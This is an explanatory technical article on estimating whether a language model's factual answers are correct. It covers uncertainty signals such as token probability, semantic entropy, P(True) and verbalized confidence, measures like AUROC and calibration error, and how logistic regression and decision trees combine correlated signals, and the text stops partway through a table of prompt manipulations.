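# Estimating whether a language model's factual answer is correct by combining many weak uncertainty signals

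## What a confidence estimate is and which signals feed it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. It nearly always answers a factual question fluently, and its false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, read much like its true ones. Confidence estimation assigns each answer a number between 0 and 1, its confidence, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct. People or software can use this number to decide whether to show the answer, look the fact up, or decline to reply.

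A confidence estimate is an estimate of p(C = 1 | x, y), the probability that answer y to question x is correct, where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in nearly this form but requires only a score that rises with the probability of error. Such a score need not equal that probability, and much of the trouble in this field comes from having only the score when the probability itself is needed.

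The estimator has no reliable document to check the answer against, so all its evidence has to come from the model and its outputs. An uncertainty signal, or signal for short, is any number computed from a model or its outputs in the hope that it tracks correctness.

The available signals depend on how much access one has to the model. Output-only signals need just the text of one or more answers. Token-probability signals need the probabilities behind that text, which only some commercial services expose. Internal signals need the model's weights. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) calls these three levels black-box, gray-box and white-box access, but other papers use "white-box" for token probabilities too. Since each signal is weak alone, several research groups train a confidence model, a small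 classifier that learns from answers already marked right or wrong and combines several signals into one confidence estimate.

### One question through every family of signals

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question about who voiced Gomez in Hanna and Barbera's television cartoons based on *The Addams Family*. The question comes from TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia questions with reference answers. The paper uses Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. When the model always takes its most probable token (greedy decoding), it correctly answers "John Astin". When it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it sometimes answers "Ted Cassidy". Both answers are real, but the probabilities and counts in the walk-through below are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

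Suppose "John Astin" consists of three tokens, "John", "Ast" and "in", with probabilities 0.70, 0.80 and 0.99, each conditional on the tokens before it. The sequence probability is their product:

P(y | x) = 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.55

The product shrinks with every extra token, so a full sentence tends to score lower than a bare name even when both give the same fact. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of summing them, which gives −0.197 here. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, or 1.22; it would be 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this length normalisation, which they say has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

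Averages also bury local doubt. In a sentence like "The voice of Gomez in those cartoons was John Astin", most tokens are close to certain once the sentence is under way, and one shaky name barely moves the mean. The lowest token probability avoids this by keeping only the smallest value in the answer, here 0.70. Token entropy looks instead at how the model spread its probability over all the candidates at one position:

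H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If the probabilities at the first position were 0.70 for "John", 0.20 for "Ted" and 0.10 for "Jackie", the entropy there would be 0.80. If the probabilities at the third position were 0.99 for "in" and 0.01 for one alternative, the entropy would be about 0.06. The entropy is higher at the first name, where a factual error would occur.

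Token probabilities mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording, and averaging them cannot separate the two. Cao and colleagues give the example of "TV" and "television", which split the probability between them, so the probability of either word alone understates the model's confidence in the answer.

One way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Suppose ten sampled answers are "John Astin" (four times), "It was John Astin" (twice), "The voice was John Astin" (once), "Ted Cassidy" (twice) and "It was Ted Cassidy" (once). The exact-match rate, the share of samples identical to the main answer "John Astin", is 0.4. This understates the agreement, since seven of the ten answers name John Astin.

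Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with exactly this, and Farquhar and colleagues refined it a year later. A second language model compares the sampled answers and puts two of them in the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question. The signal is then the entropy over groups c:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

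P(c | x) is the summed probability of the sampled answers in a group, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. Where a service hides its token probabilities, the share of samples in each group does the job, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version performs about as well. The ten answers above form two groups with shares of 0.7 and 0.3:

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61

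Counting the five wordings as five separate answers would have given an entropy of 1.47. For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0, when all mean the same, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all differ in meaning.

The result depends on how one draws the samples. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Near 0 the model almost always takes its most probable token, and higher values let less probable ones through. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy and a separate one at 0.1 to grade. The grouping step can also go wrong. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found their grouping model right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues report a typical error on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1 October 1998" and others "1998", so the procedure counted two meanings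 and the entropy was high even though the answer was correct.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer. Semantic entropy measures the first, so it is 0.61 whether the system shows "John Astin" or "Ted Cassidy", though the two deserve quite different confidence. The share of samples that agree with the answer shown, 0.7 for Astin and 0.3 for Cassidy, measures the second. Lin and colleagues report that scores of this second kind predict the correctness of a given response more reliably. They also replace the yes-or-no test of equivalence with graded similarity, since answers can be partly alike. In their example, a question asks which city had Zeus as its patron god, and the replies "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor wholly different.

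No agreement signal can detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Semantic entropy, for example, is 0 whenever all the samples give the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Taparia and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B, when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, consistently answered "The Gangster" instead of the correct answer, "The Kentuckian".

Another family of signals comes from asking the model a further question. One is P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true when a prompt asks it to judge. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) proposed it. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the prompt lists the sampled answers, then gives the main one and asks whether it is "(a) True" or "(b) False". P(True) is the probability of "a" as the next token. GPT-4's token probabilities were not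 public at the time, so Farquhar and colleagues asked it ten times and used the share of "yes" replies.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to overestimate how plausible their own sampled answers are, and that showing a model several of its alternative answers first improves its judgement. Worked examples in the prompt also helped, more by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the true frequencies than by separating right answers from wrong ones.

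Verbalized confidence is the number the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Collecting it requires access only to the model's text output. A model might well write "95" about John Astin, but overconfidence is common in these numbers, so it might also write "95" about Ted Cassidy. Verbalized confidence can still be useful for ranking answers. In a comparison by Kang and colleagues on TriviaQA, verbalized confidence from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, narrowly beat every other signal that needed no labelled training data. On the same questions with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than several of those signals.

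Internal signals come from the numbers a network computes while producing each token, such as its hidden states (the lists of numbers at each layer) and its attention weights (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones). Some signals measure how these numbers change from layer to layer. Others come from a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

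The families differ greatly in how long they take to compute. On six open models, Cao and colleagues found that perplexity added less than 0.05% to the time needed to generate the answer, P(True) added between 7% and 14%, and semantic entropy, with only five extra samples per question, added roughly 250% to 325%.

### Where the labels come from

To train a confidence model, or even to test one signal, researchers need answers already labeled correct or wrong. They usually get these labels by comparing a language model's answers with the reference answers in a question set. The hard part is deciding whether a free-form answer matches its reference.

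Word overlap is the cheap method. Taparia and colleagues, in the main text of their paper, count an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score is at least 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest run of words, not necessarily adjacent, that the answer shares with the reference. On short answers this is crude: "John Wayne" shares one word of two with "John Astin", scores 0.5, and passes. (The appendix of the same paper describes another rule, under which the answer and the reference must imply each other, so it is not quite clear which labels stand behind the results.)

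Grading by a second language model has become a common alternative. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the question, the reference answers and the proposed answer, and asked for a single word, "True" or "False", with partly correct answers counting as false. They told it to judge real-world accuracy and use the references only as help. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 the narrower question of whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. A true answer missing from the reference list could therefore be accepted under the first prompt and rejected under the second. Farquhar and colleagues compared the automatic grades with human judgement before relying on them. Kang and colleagues warn that the grading model may have its own biases. Errors in the grades affect every performance figure calculated from them.

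### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the most common measure of a signal's quality. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a signal such as entropy, where high values mean doubt, one flips the sign before computing AUROC.

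Calibration is a different property. A score is calibrated if answers with confidence 0.8 turn out right 80% of the time, those with 0.3 right 30% of the time, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the departure from this. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

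ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − average confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total number of answers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Two bins of five answers are enough for the toy data below.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.6 |
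| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 6 | yes | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| 7 | no | 0.93 | 0.4 |
| 8 | no | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 9 | no | 0.91 | 0.4 |
| 10 | no | 0.90 | 0.4 |

Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Score A ranks the correct answer higher in 24 of them, so its AUROC is 0.96. The exception is the pair in which answer 6, which is correct, ranks below answer 5, which is wrong. But every answer scores at least 0.90, although half are wrong. The top five answers have an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.17. The bottom five have an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.2, a gap of 0.72. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.445.

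Score B is better calibrated than A but worse at ranking answers. Of the five answers at 0.6, three are correct, and of the five at 0.4, two are correct, so its ECE is 0. Of the 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, it orders 9 properly and ties on 12. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. Score A is the better choice for discarding the least reliable third of a model's answers. But A as it stands would badly mislead someone weighing the harm of a mistake against the effort of a check, because that decision needs calibrated probabilities.

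Poor calibration is often the easier fault to repair. Temperature scaling, the standard repair for neural networks, divides the raw scores a network computes for its options (its logits, z) by one positive constant T before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top option has a probability of 0.84 at a temperature T of 1 and 0.63 at T = 2. The same operation makes sampled text more random, but here the aim is to make the probabilities match how often the answers are correct. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes choosing the T that maximises the model's likelihood on held-out data. Scaling keeps the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which later work cites for the method, found it the simplest of the corrections it tested and often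 the most effective. Kadavath and colleagues report that language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that a temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration.

A single temperature has limits. The logit of a yes-or-no probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and dividing it by T moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it. At T = 2.5 the ECE of score A falls only to about 0.27, because the lowest-scored wrong answers still get more than 0.7. Platt scaling adds an offset by fitting a logistic regression, which multiplies the logit by a slope, adds a constant, and converts the result back to a probability. A slope of 2.68 and a constant of −7.93 bring the ECE down to about 0.03. (Those values were fitted to these same ten answers; a real fit uses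 separate data.) The AUROC stays at 0.96 because the order of the answers doesn't change. For the same reason, no rescaling of this kind can improve the AUROC of score B, so a confidence model's ranking has to come from the signals themselves.

### How weak a single signal is

Cao and colleagues tested 15 signals, their own among them, on Natural Questions, a set built from real Google searches. They used 3,610 questions and six open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Three of the signals gave these AUROCs:

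| Model | Perplexity | P(True) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.697 | 0.550 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.546 | 0.756 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.712 | 0.488 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.760 | 0.680 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.744 | 0.727 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.708 | 0.725 | 0.779 |

An AUROC of 0.70 means that in three of every ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one. P(True) for Mistral 7B does slightly worse than chance. The highest AUROC for any signal on any of the six models was 0.830.

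The P(True) results here call for some caution because these models are small and the signal seems to improve with size. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same tendency in models of up to 70 billion parameters and suggested that P(True) might become more competitive in very capable models. In their tests, P(True) averaged 0.698 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy.

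The ranking of signals also changes between question sets, so the best signal on one set may not be the best on another. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy beats perplexity for all six models. On TriviaQA, with the same models and grading, perplexity beats semantic entropy for all six, scoring 0.856 to 0.888 against 0.823 to 0.844.

Which signal works best also depends on the model. Taparia and colleagues compared two ways of provoking disagreement among a model's answers on TriviaQA, measuring semantic entropy over five answers each time. They either sampled five answers to the same question or had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rephrase the question five times and took one greedy answer to each version. Resampling was the better signal for Llama 3 8B, with an AUROC of 0.731 against 0.705, while rephrasing was clearly better for Gemma 3 27B, with 0.761 against 0.636. They take this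 as a sign that the larger model's errors have more to do with how the question is phrased than with chance in the sampling. That may be right, but the two models come from different families, and neither signal rose or fell steadily across the five sizes of Gemma 3 they tested. A third signal, disagreement among five lightly retrained copies of the model, had an AUROC of 0.50 for both models, which is no better than guessing.

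Figures from different papers are also hard to compare because the sampling set-ups and grading differ, so comparisons within one paper are safer. For example, semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA has an AUROC of 0.731 in the resampling test of Taparia and colleagues, 0.799 in the survey by Kang and colleagues and 0.823 in the work of Cao and colleagues. That nine-point gap is as large as many of the gains reported for new methods.

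Taparia and colleagues also grouped the TriviaQA questions by whether resampling and rephrasing each produced low, middle or high disagreement. The model was wrong 17% of the time when both kinds of disagreement were low and 83% of the time when both were high.

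## Why combining weak signals helps, and where the gain stops

Taparia and colleagues found the error rates of 17% and 83% by looking at two kinds of disagreement together, though neither kind ranks answers very well alone. Bayes' rule explains why the pair is more informative and shows how to combine any number of signals.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 0.75 means odds of 3. The prior odds that an answer is correct, before looking at any signal, depend only on how often the model is right. Each value of a signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that value is among correct answers as among wrong ones. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

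Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, so the prior odds that an answer is correct are 1.5. For one answer, the token-probability signal takes a value twice as common among correct answers as among incorrect ones, and the agreement signal takes a value three times as common. Token probability alone would raise the odds to 3, a probability of 0.75. Agreement alone would raise them to 4.5, a probability of 0.82. Together they would raise the odds to 1.5 × 2 × 3 = 9, a probability of 0.90.

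Multiplying the two ratios is only legitimate if the signals are independent given correctness. Among correct answers taken alone, knowing one signal must give no information about the other, and the same must hold among wrong answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With π for the share of answers that are correct and s₁ to sₙ for the signals:

ln [P(C = 1 | s₁…sₙ) / P(C = 0 | s₁…sₙ)] = ln [π / (1 − π)] + Σ ln [p(sᵢ | C = 1) / p(sᵢ | C = 0)]

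Logistic regression follows from this with one more assumption. Let each signal have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution among correct answers and another among wrong ones, with the same standard deviation but different averages. Scale the signal so that this standard deviation is 1, and write μ₁ and μ₀ for the two averages and d = μ₁ − μ₀ for the gap, or separation. The log-likelihood ratio is then

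−(s − μ₁)² / 2 + (s − μ₀)² / 2 = d × (s − (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2)

The squared terms cancel and leave a straight line in s. Adding up such lines gives a constant plus a weighted sum of the signals, and converting the log-odds back to a probability gives

P(C = 1 | s₁…sₙ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢ sᵢ)))

This is the formula of logistic regression. If the signals were independent given correctness, each weight would be that signal's d. In practice, fitting finds the constant and weights that make the training labels most probable, so it can adjust for signals that overlap.

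### What correlation takes away

Signals from one language model share some of their errors. An obscure question tends to lower the token probabilities and scatter the sampled answers, even when the model answers correctly. A popular misconception tends to raise the token probabilities and make the sampled answers agree, so both signals suggest that a wrong answer is correct.

The cost is easy to work out for n equally good signals. Let each have separation d, and let every pair have correlation r within each class, meaning among the correct answers alone and among the wrong answers alone. Since no signal deserves more weight than another, the best combination is the plain sum. The gap between the two class averages of the sum is nd. Its variance within a class is n + n(n − 1)r, because each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the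 combined separation:

D = nd / √(n + n(n − 1)r) = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The difference between their scores is normal with mean equal to the separation D and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(D / √2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

A signal with an AUROC of 0.65, weak but typical of the poorer ones, has a separation of about 0.54. Combining several such signals gives these AUROCs:

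| Number of signals | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Ten weak signals combine into a strong one if they are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, ten signals reach only 0.70, and adding more of the same kind never gets past 0.71. As n grows, D approaches d / √r, the value that 1/r independent signals would give. An unlimited number of signals is therefore equivalent to two independent ones at r = 0.5, and to five at r = 0.2. Someone who already has five versions of token probability would do better to add one signal of a different kind than a sixth version. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) give this lack of diversity as the likely reason that combining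 token-probability signals with each other helped little.

The numbers in the table depend on the signals being normally distributed, with the same spread and correlation in both classes. Real signals fit these assumptions less well. For example, agreement among ten samples can take only eleven values and is often at the maximum. The numbers therefore indicate the rough size of the effect but don't predict the result for a particular model.

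Ignoring correlation between signals also damages calibration. For n equally good signals with pairwise correlation r, the evidence should be added as if the signals were independent, then divided by 1 + (n − 1)r. With ten signals at r = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so if simple addition gives a confidence of 0.99 from even prior odds, the correct confidence is 0.70. Like temperature scaling, this correction doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

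Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, observed this pattern when they combined the confidences of two language models that had read each other's reasoning. If the two agree on an answer with confidences c₁ and c₂, adding their log-odds gives

c = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

Two confidences of 0.7 thus become 0.84. Elahi and colleagues then multiplied the summed log-odds by a discount fitted on separate validation data. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which would turn the 0.84 into 0.75. For one of their two methods, the discount reduced the ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 when the confidences came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated them, while the ranking of answers hardly changed.

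In the equal-signal model, a discount of 0.65 on two signals corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. This is only an analogy for signals taken from a single model. Elahi and colleagues' method also switches to a model's revised answer only when its confidence has risen enough, so part of the discount may correct for that selection rather than for shared evidence.

### Signals of unequal strength

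For two signals with separations d₁ and d₂, the best weighted sum has a separation given by

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r d₁d₂) / (1 − r²)

If d₂ equals r × d₁, then D equals d₁ and the second signal adds nothing. For example, if the first signal has an AUROC of 0.65 and its correlation with the second is 0.5, a second signal with an AUROC of 0.58 doesn't improve the combination. The second signal does better than chance on its own, but the first already contains all of its information about correctness.

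A still weaker second signal can be more useful. When d₂ is 0, the second signal alone has an AUROC of 0.5, but D = d₁ / √(1 − r²), which is larger than d₁. At r = 0.8, combining the two signals raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74.

A signal that is useless on its own can still improve a combination, as answer length shows. A low sequence probability may reflect doubt or just a long answer. If right and wrong answers are equally long on average, length alone can't be used to tell them apart, but it explains part of the variation in sequence probability, and a regression can subtract that part. Length normalisation makes much the same correction without fitting a weight. Testing signals one at a time and discarding the weak ones can therefore throw away useful information. For the same reason, a signal that rises with correctness on its own may get a negative weight in the fitted combination.

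*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* reports that the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between predictors with effects in the same direction went from −0.2 to 0.4. This does not contradict the formulas above, because the two analyses hold different quantities constant. The paper's analysis kept the adjusted odds ratios constant, which amounts to keeping the regression weights constant, and under that condition a higher correlation makes each predictor stronger by itself. The formulas keep the strength of each individual signal constant, which is the relevant comparison for someone choosing among signals whose separate AUROCs are already known.

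### First-token confidence and semantic agreement

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, provide a good test of the argument, because they measured two signals, the correlation between them and the gain from combining them. One signal is first-token confidence. The model writes a single greedy answer, and the procedure skips punctuation, spaces and lead-ins such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It takes the 100 highest probabilities at that position, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes their entropy H:

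φ = 1 − H / ln 100

The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. In the Gomez example, the entropy at the first token was 0.80, so φ is 0.83.

The other signal is semantic agreement. Gabriel and Wang drew ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, grouped them by meaning, and measured the share in the same group as the greedy answer. They ran three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, which covers many little-known people and things. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers.

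First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for semantic agreement, which requires generating about eleven times as much text. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang claim that first-token confidence matches semantic agreement, not that it is better in every case. They then fitted a logistic regression on both signals and compared its AUROC with that of first-token confidence alone. The last column of the table shows what the two-signal formula predicts from their other figures and is not one of their results.

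| Question set and model | AUROC, first token | AUROC, agreement | Correlation | Gain from adding agreement | Gain predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.76 | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.59 | +0.009 | +0.011 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.75 | +0.012 | +0.011 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.74 | +0.019 | +0.014 |
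| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.54 | +0.045 | +0.031 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.67 | +0.024 | +0.013 |

The prediction needs one adjustment. Gabriel and Wang computed each correlation over all answers together, and two signals that both track correctness will correlate across the whole set even if they are independent within each class. With a for the model's accuracy and v = a(1 − a), the overall correlation is

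r_all = (r + v d₁d₂) / √((1 + v d₁²)(1 + v d₂²))

Solving this for r gives correlations within each class of roughly 0.46 to 0.67, with an average of 0.58. The predicted gains average 0.016, compared with 0.021 in the experiment. If the signals had been independent given correctness, the same formula would have predicted an average gain of about 0.065. Overlap seems to have removed about two thirds of the possible improvement, and the largest gain came where the overlap was smallest.

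The close agreement is partly luck, since neither signal is likely to be normally distributed. Gabriel and Wang also don't mention testing the regression on held-out questions, which may inflate the gains, though not by much with only two weights and 1,000 answers. They acknowledge that using a Qwen model as grader could favour the Qwen answers.

Gabriel and Wang explain the overlap by arguing that, on short factual questions, the first token mostly determines the model's answer. If so, drawing ten samples uses extra compute to estimate a distribution that a single pass already provides. The explanation would be less convincing for long answers, where the first word may determine very little, and they don't claim that their result applies there.

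Length is not a useful correcting signal here. After controlling for correctness, its correlation with first-token confidence was between −0.02 and −0.05 in four of the six cases and about −0.18 in the other two. If length had no other connection with correctness, even a correlation of −0.18 would raise the separation by less than 2%.

### The combiners compared

The simplest way to combine signals is an average with fixed weights, Σ wᵢ sᵢ. It needs no labelled answers, but a person has to choose the weights in advance. BSDetector, an early system, averages a model's self-reported confidence and the consistency of its sampled answers in this way, and needs a coefficient to balance the two.

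CoCoA, short for Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches, avoids the coefficient by multiplying. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, derive it from the expected loss of giving answer y when the model, sampled again, would give some other answer y′. If the loss is 1 whenever the two differ at all, the expected loss is 1 − p(y | x), which is just the sequence probability turned round. If the loss is 1 − s(y, y′), where s is a similarity in meaning between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the average dissimilarity. CoCoA takes the product of a token-probability term u and the average dissimilarity over M samples:

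U(y | x) = u(y | x) × (1/M) Σ (1 − s(y, yᵢ))

The term u can be 1 − p(y | x) or −ln p(y | x), among others. In the Gomez example, "John Astin" has a probability of 0.55 and disagrees in meaning with three of the ten samples, so using 1 − p(y | x) gives U = 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. "Ted Cassidy" disagrees with seven of the ten, so if its probability is 0.20, U = 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The product is large only when both terms are large, so an answer that matches every sample gets an uncertainty of 0, however low its probability. Chauhan and colleagues implement CoCoA differently, as a product of two confidences (the length-normalised probability and the similarity), so a low value of either one lowers the result. The two versions can therefore score an answer differently when its signals conflict.

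Vashurin and colleagues report that the product did better than a sum of the same two terms. But the logarithm of the product is an equally weighted sum of the terms' logarithms, so CoCoA is still a fixed-weight rule and can't reduce the weight of a signal that is uninformative for a particular model. The expected loss also compares the answer only with the model's other answers, not with the truth, so U is a score for ranking and not a calibrated probability.

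Labelled answers make it possible to fit the weights. In the tuned weighted average that Chauhan and colleagues test, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and a search program tries 1,000 settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. The constraint keeps the fit stable but excludes negative weights, so this combiner can't subtract a correcting signal such as length. It also can't accumulate evidence, because an average never exceeds its highest input. With even prior odds, two independent confidences of 0.7 should combine to give 0.84, but any weighted average of them gives 0.7.

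Logistic regression lifts both restrictions, because it fits a constant and a weight of any sign or size for each signal. With 20 signals, that makes 21 numbers to fit. When signals overlap heavily, many sets of weights fit almost equally well, and a penalty on large weights keeps random variation in the sample from deciding among them. The main limitation is that each signal has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the other signals are. If low token probability matters in short answers but not in long ones, the plain formula can't express that. A similar problem arises when the signals have different spreads or correlations for correct and incorrect answers, because the squared terms no longer cancel. Adding squares and products of signals as inputs can help, but with 20 signals, the pairwise products alone require 190 more weights.

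Decision trees can represent such conditions directly. A tree might check whether agreement is below 0.6 and, if so, whether the lowest token probability is below 0.3. It then outputs the fraction of correct answers among the training answers that met the same conditions. A single tree changes a lot when the data changes slightly. A random forest grows many trees on random resamples of the labelled answers and averages their results, which removes much of this instability. Boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. This can capture finer patterns, but it can also fit noise in the labels.

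The flexibility of decision trees requires more labelled answers. A tree with four successive splits divides 500 labelled answers among 16 end points, about 31 each. If the language model is wrong 10% of the time, an average end point has about three wrong answers from which to estimate an error rate. Logistic regression uses all 500 answers to fit every weight. This fits the experience of Chauhan and colleagues, whose weighted average and logistic regression often levelled off after 100 to 200 labelled answers, while their two tree methods took 300 to 500.

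## Features made by altering the prompt: an early logistic regression model

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a confidence model for a small system that answers a question by marking a stretch of words in a passage. They trained the system on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar question sets. When the system gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time elsewhere. The confidence model was a random forest with seven inputs: the five highest probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. Using the forest to choose which questions to answer, the system could answer 56.1% of them at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% using the top probability alone. Without passage length, the figure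 fell to 51.7%. Passage length varies greatly between question sets, so this input probably helped the forest estimate how reliable the probabilities were.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, gave boosted decision trees a similar set of inputs: the answer's probability, the entropy over the candidate answers, the perplexity of the input, and the lengths of input and answer. The extra inputs helped little. On a hard multiple-choice set, the trees lowered the ECE from 0.144 to 0.088, but temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered it to 0.075. The trees did better only on questions answered from a passage, where their ECE was 0.004 lower. Jiang and colleagues also paraphrased the candidate answers, because one model gave the correct answer "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and its synonym "dedicated" 0.94. They translated each candidate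 into German and back to get paraphrases, then added up their probabilities.

By 2023 the strongest commercial models no longer exposed their token probabilities. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) therefore uses probabilities from a different model. GPT-4 answers a question and states a confidence c₁. Llama 2 70B answers the same question, and c₂ is the probability it assigns to its own answer. The combined confidence is (1 − α)c₁ + αc₂, and α = 0.4 worked best for GPT-4.

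The paper's main measure, which it calls AUC, ranks the answers by confidence and averages the accuracy over every cut-off, from keeping only the most confident answers to keeping all of them. This is different from AUROC. Random confidence would score the same as the model's overall accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4 over twelve multiple-choice question sets. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5%, Llama's probabilities 82.1% and the mixture 83.4%. Replacing the stated confidence with one built from repeated samples raised the mixture's average to 84.6%. The mixture's AUROC was 0.699 without the repeated samples and 0.741 with them. Much of Llama's contribution came from breaking ties, because GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions. Even with α at only 0.001, the mixture scored 83.0%.

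### Six manipulations

In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) estimated whether a model's answer was correct using only the text of its answers. They expected a correct answer to stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. They collected answers in six ways and trained a logistic regression on how much the answers varied.

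The example is a SQuAD question, "In what country is Normandy located?" The passage calls Normandy a region of France but also mentions raiders from Denmark, Iceland and Norway.

| Manipulation | What happens | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The prompt stays the same and the model answers several times | France, Denmark, Iceland, Norway |
| Paraphrasing | Translation software turns the passage into French and back | Iceland |
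| Reordering sentences | Five sentences that contain names move to random places | Denmark |
| Repeating entities | One sentence that contains a name appears again | France |
| Removing stop words | Common words such as "the" and "to" disappear, but negations stay | Norway |
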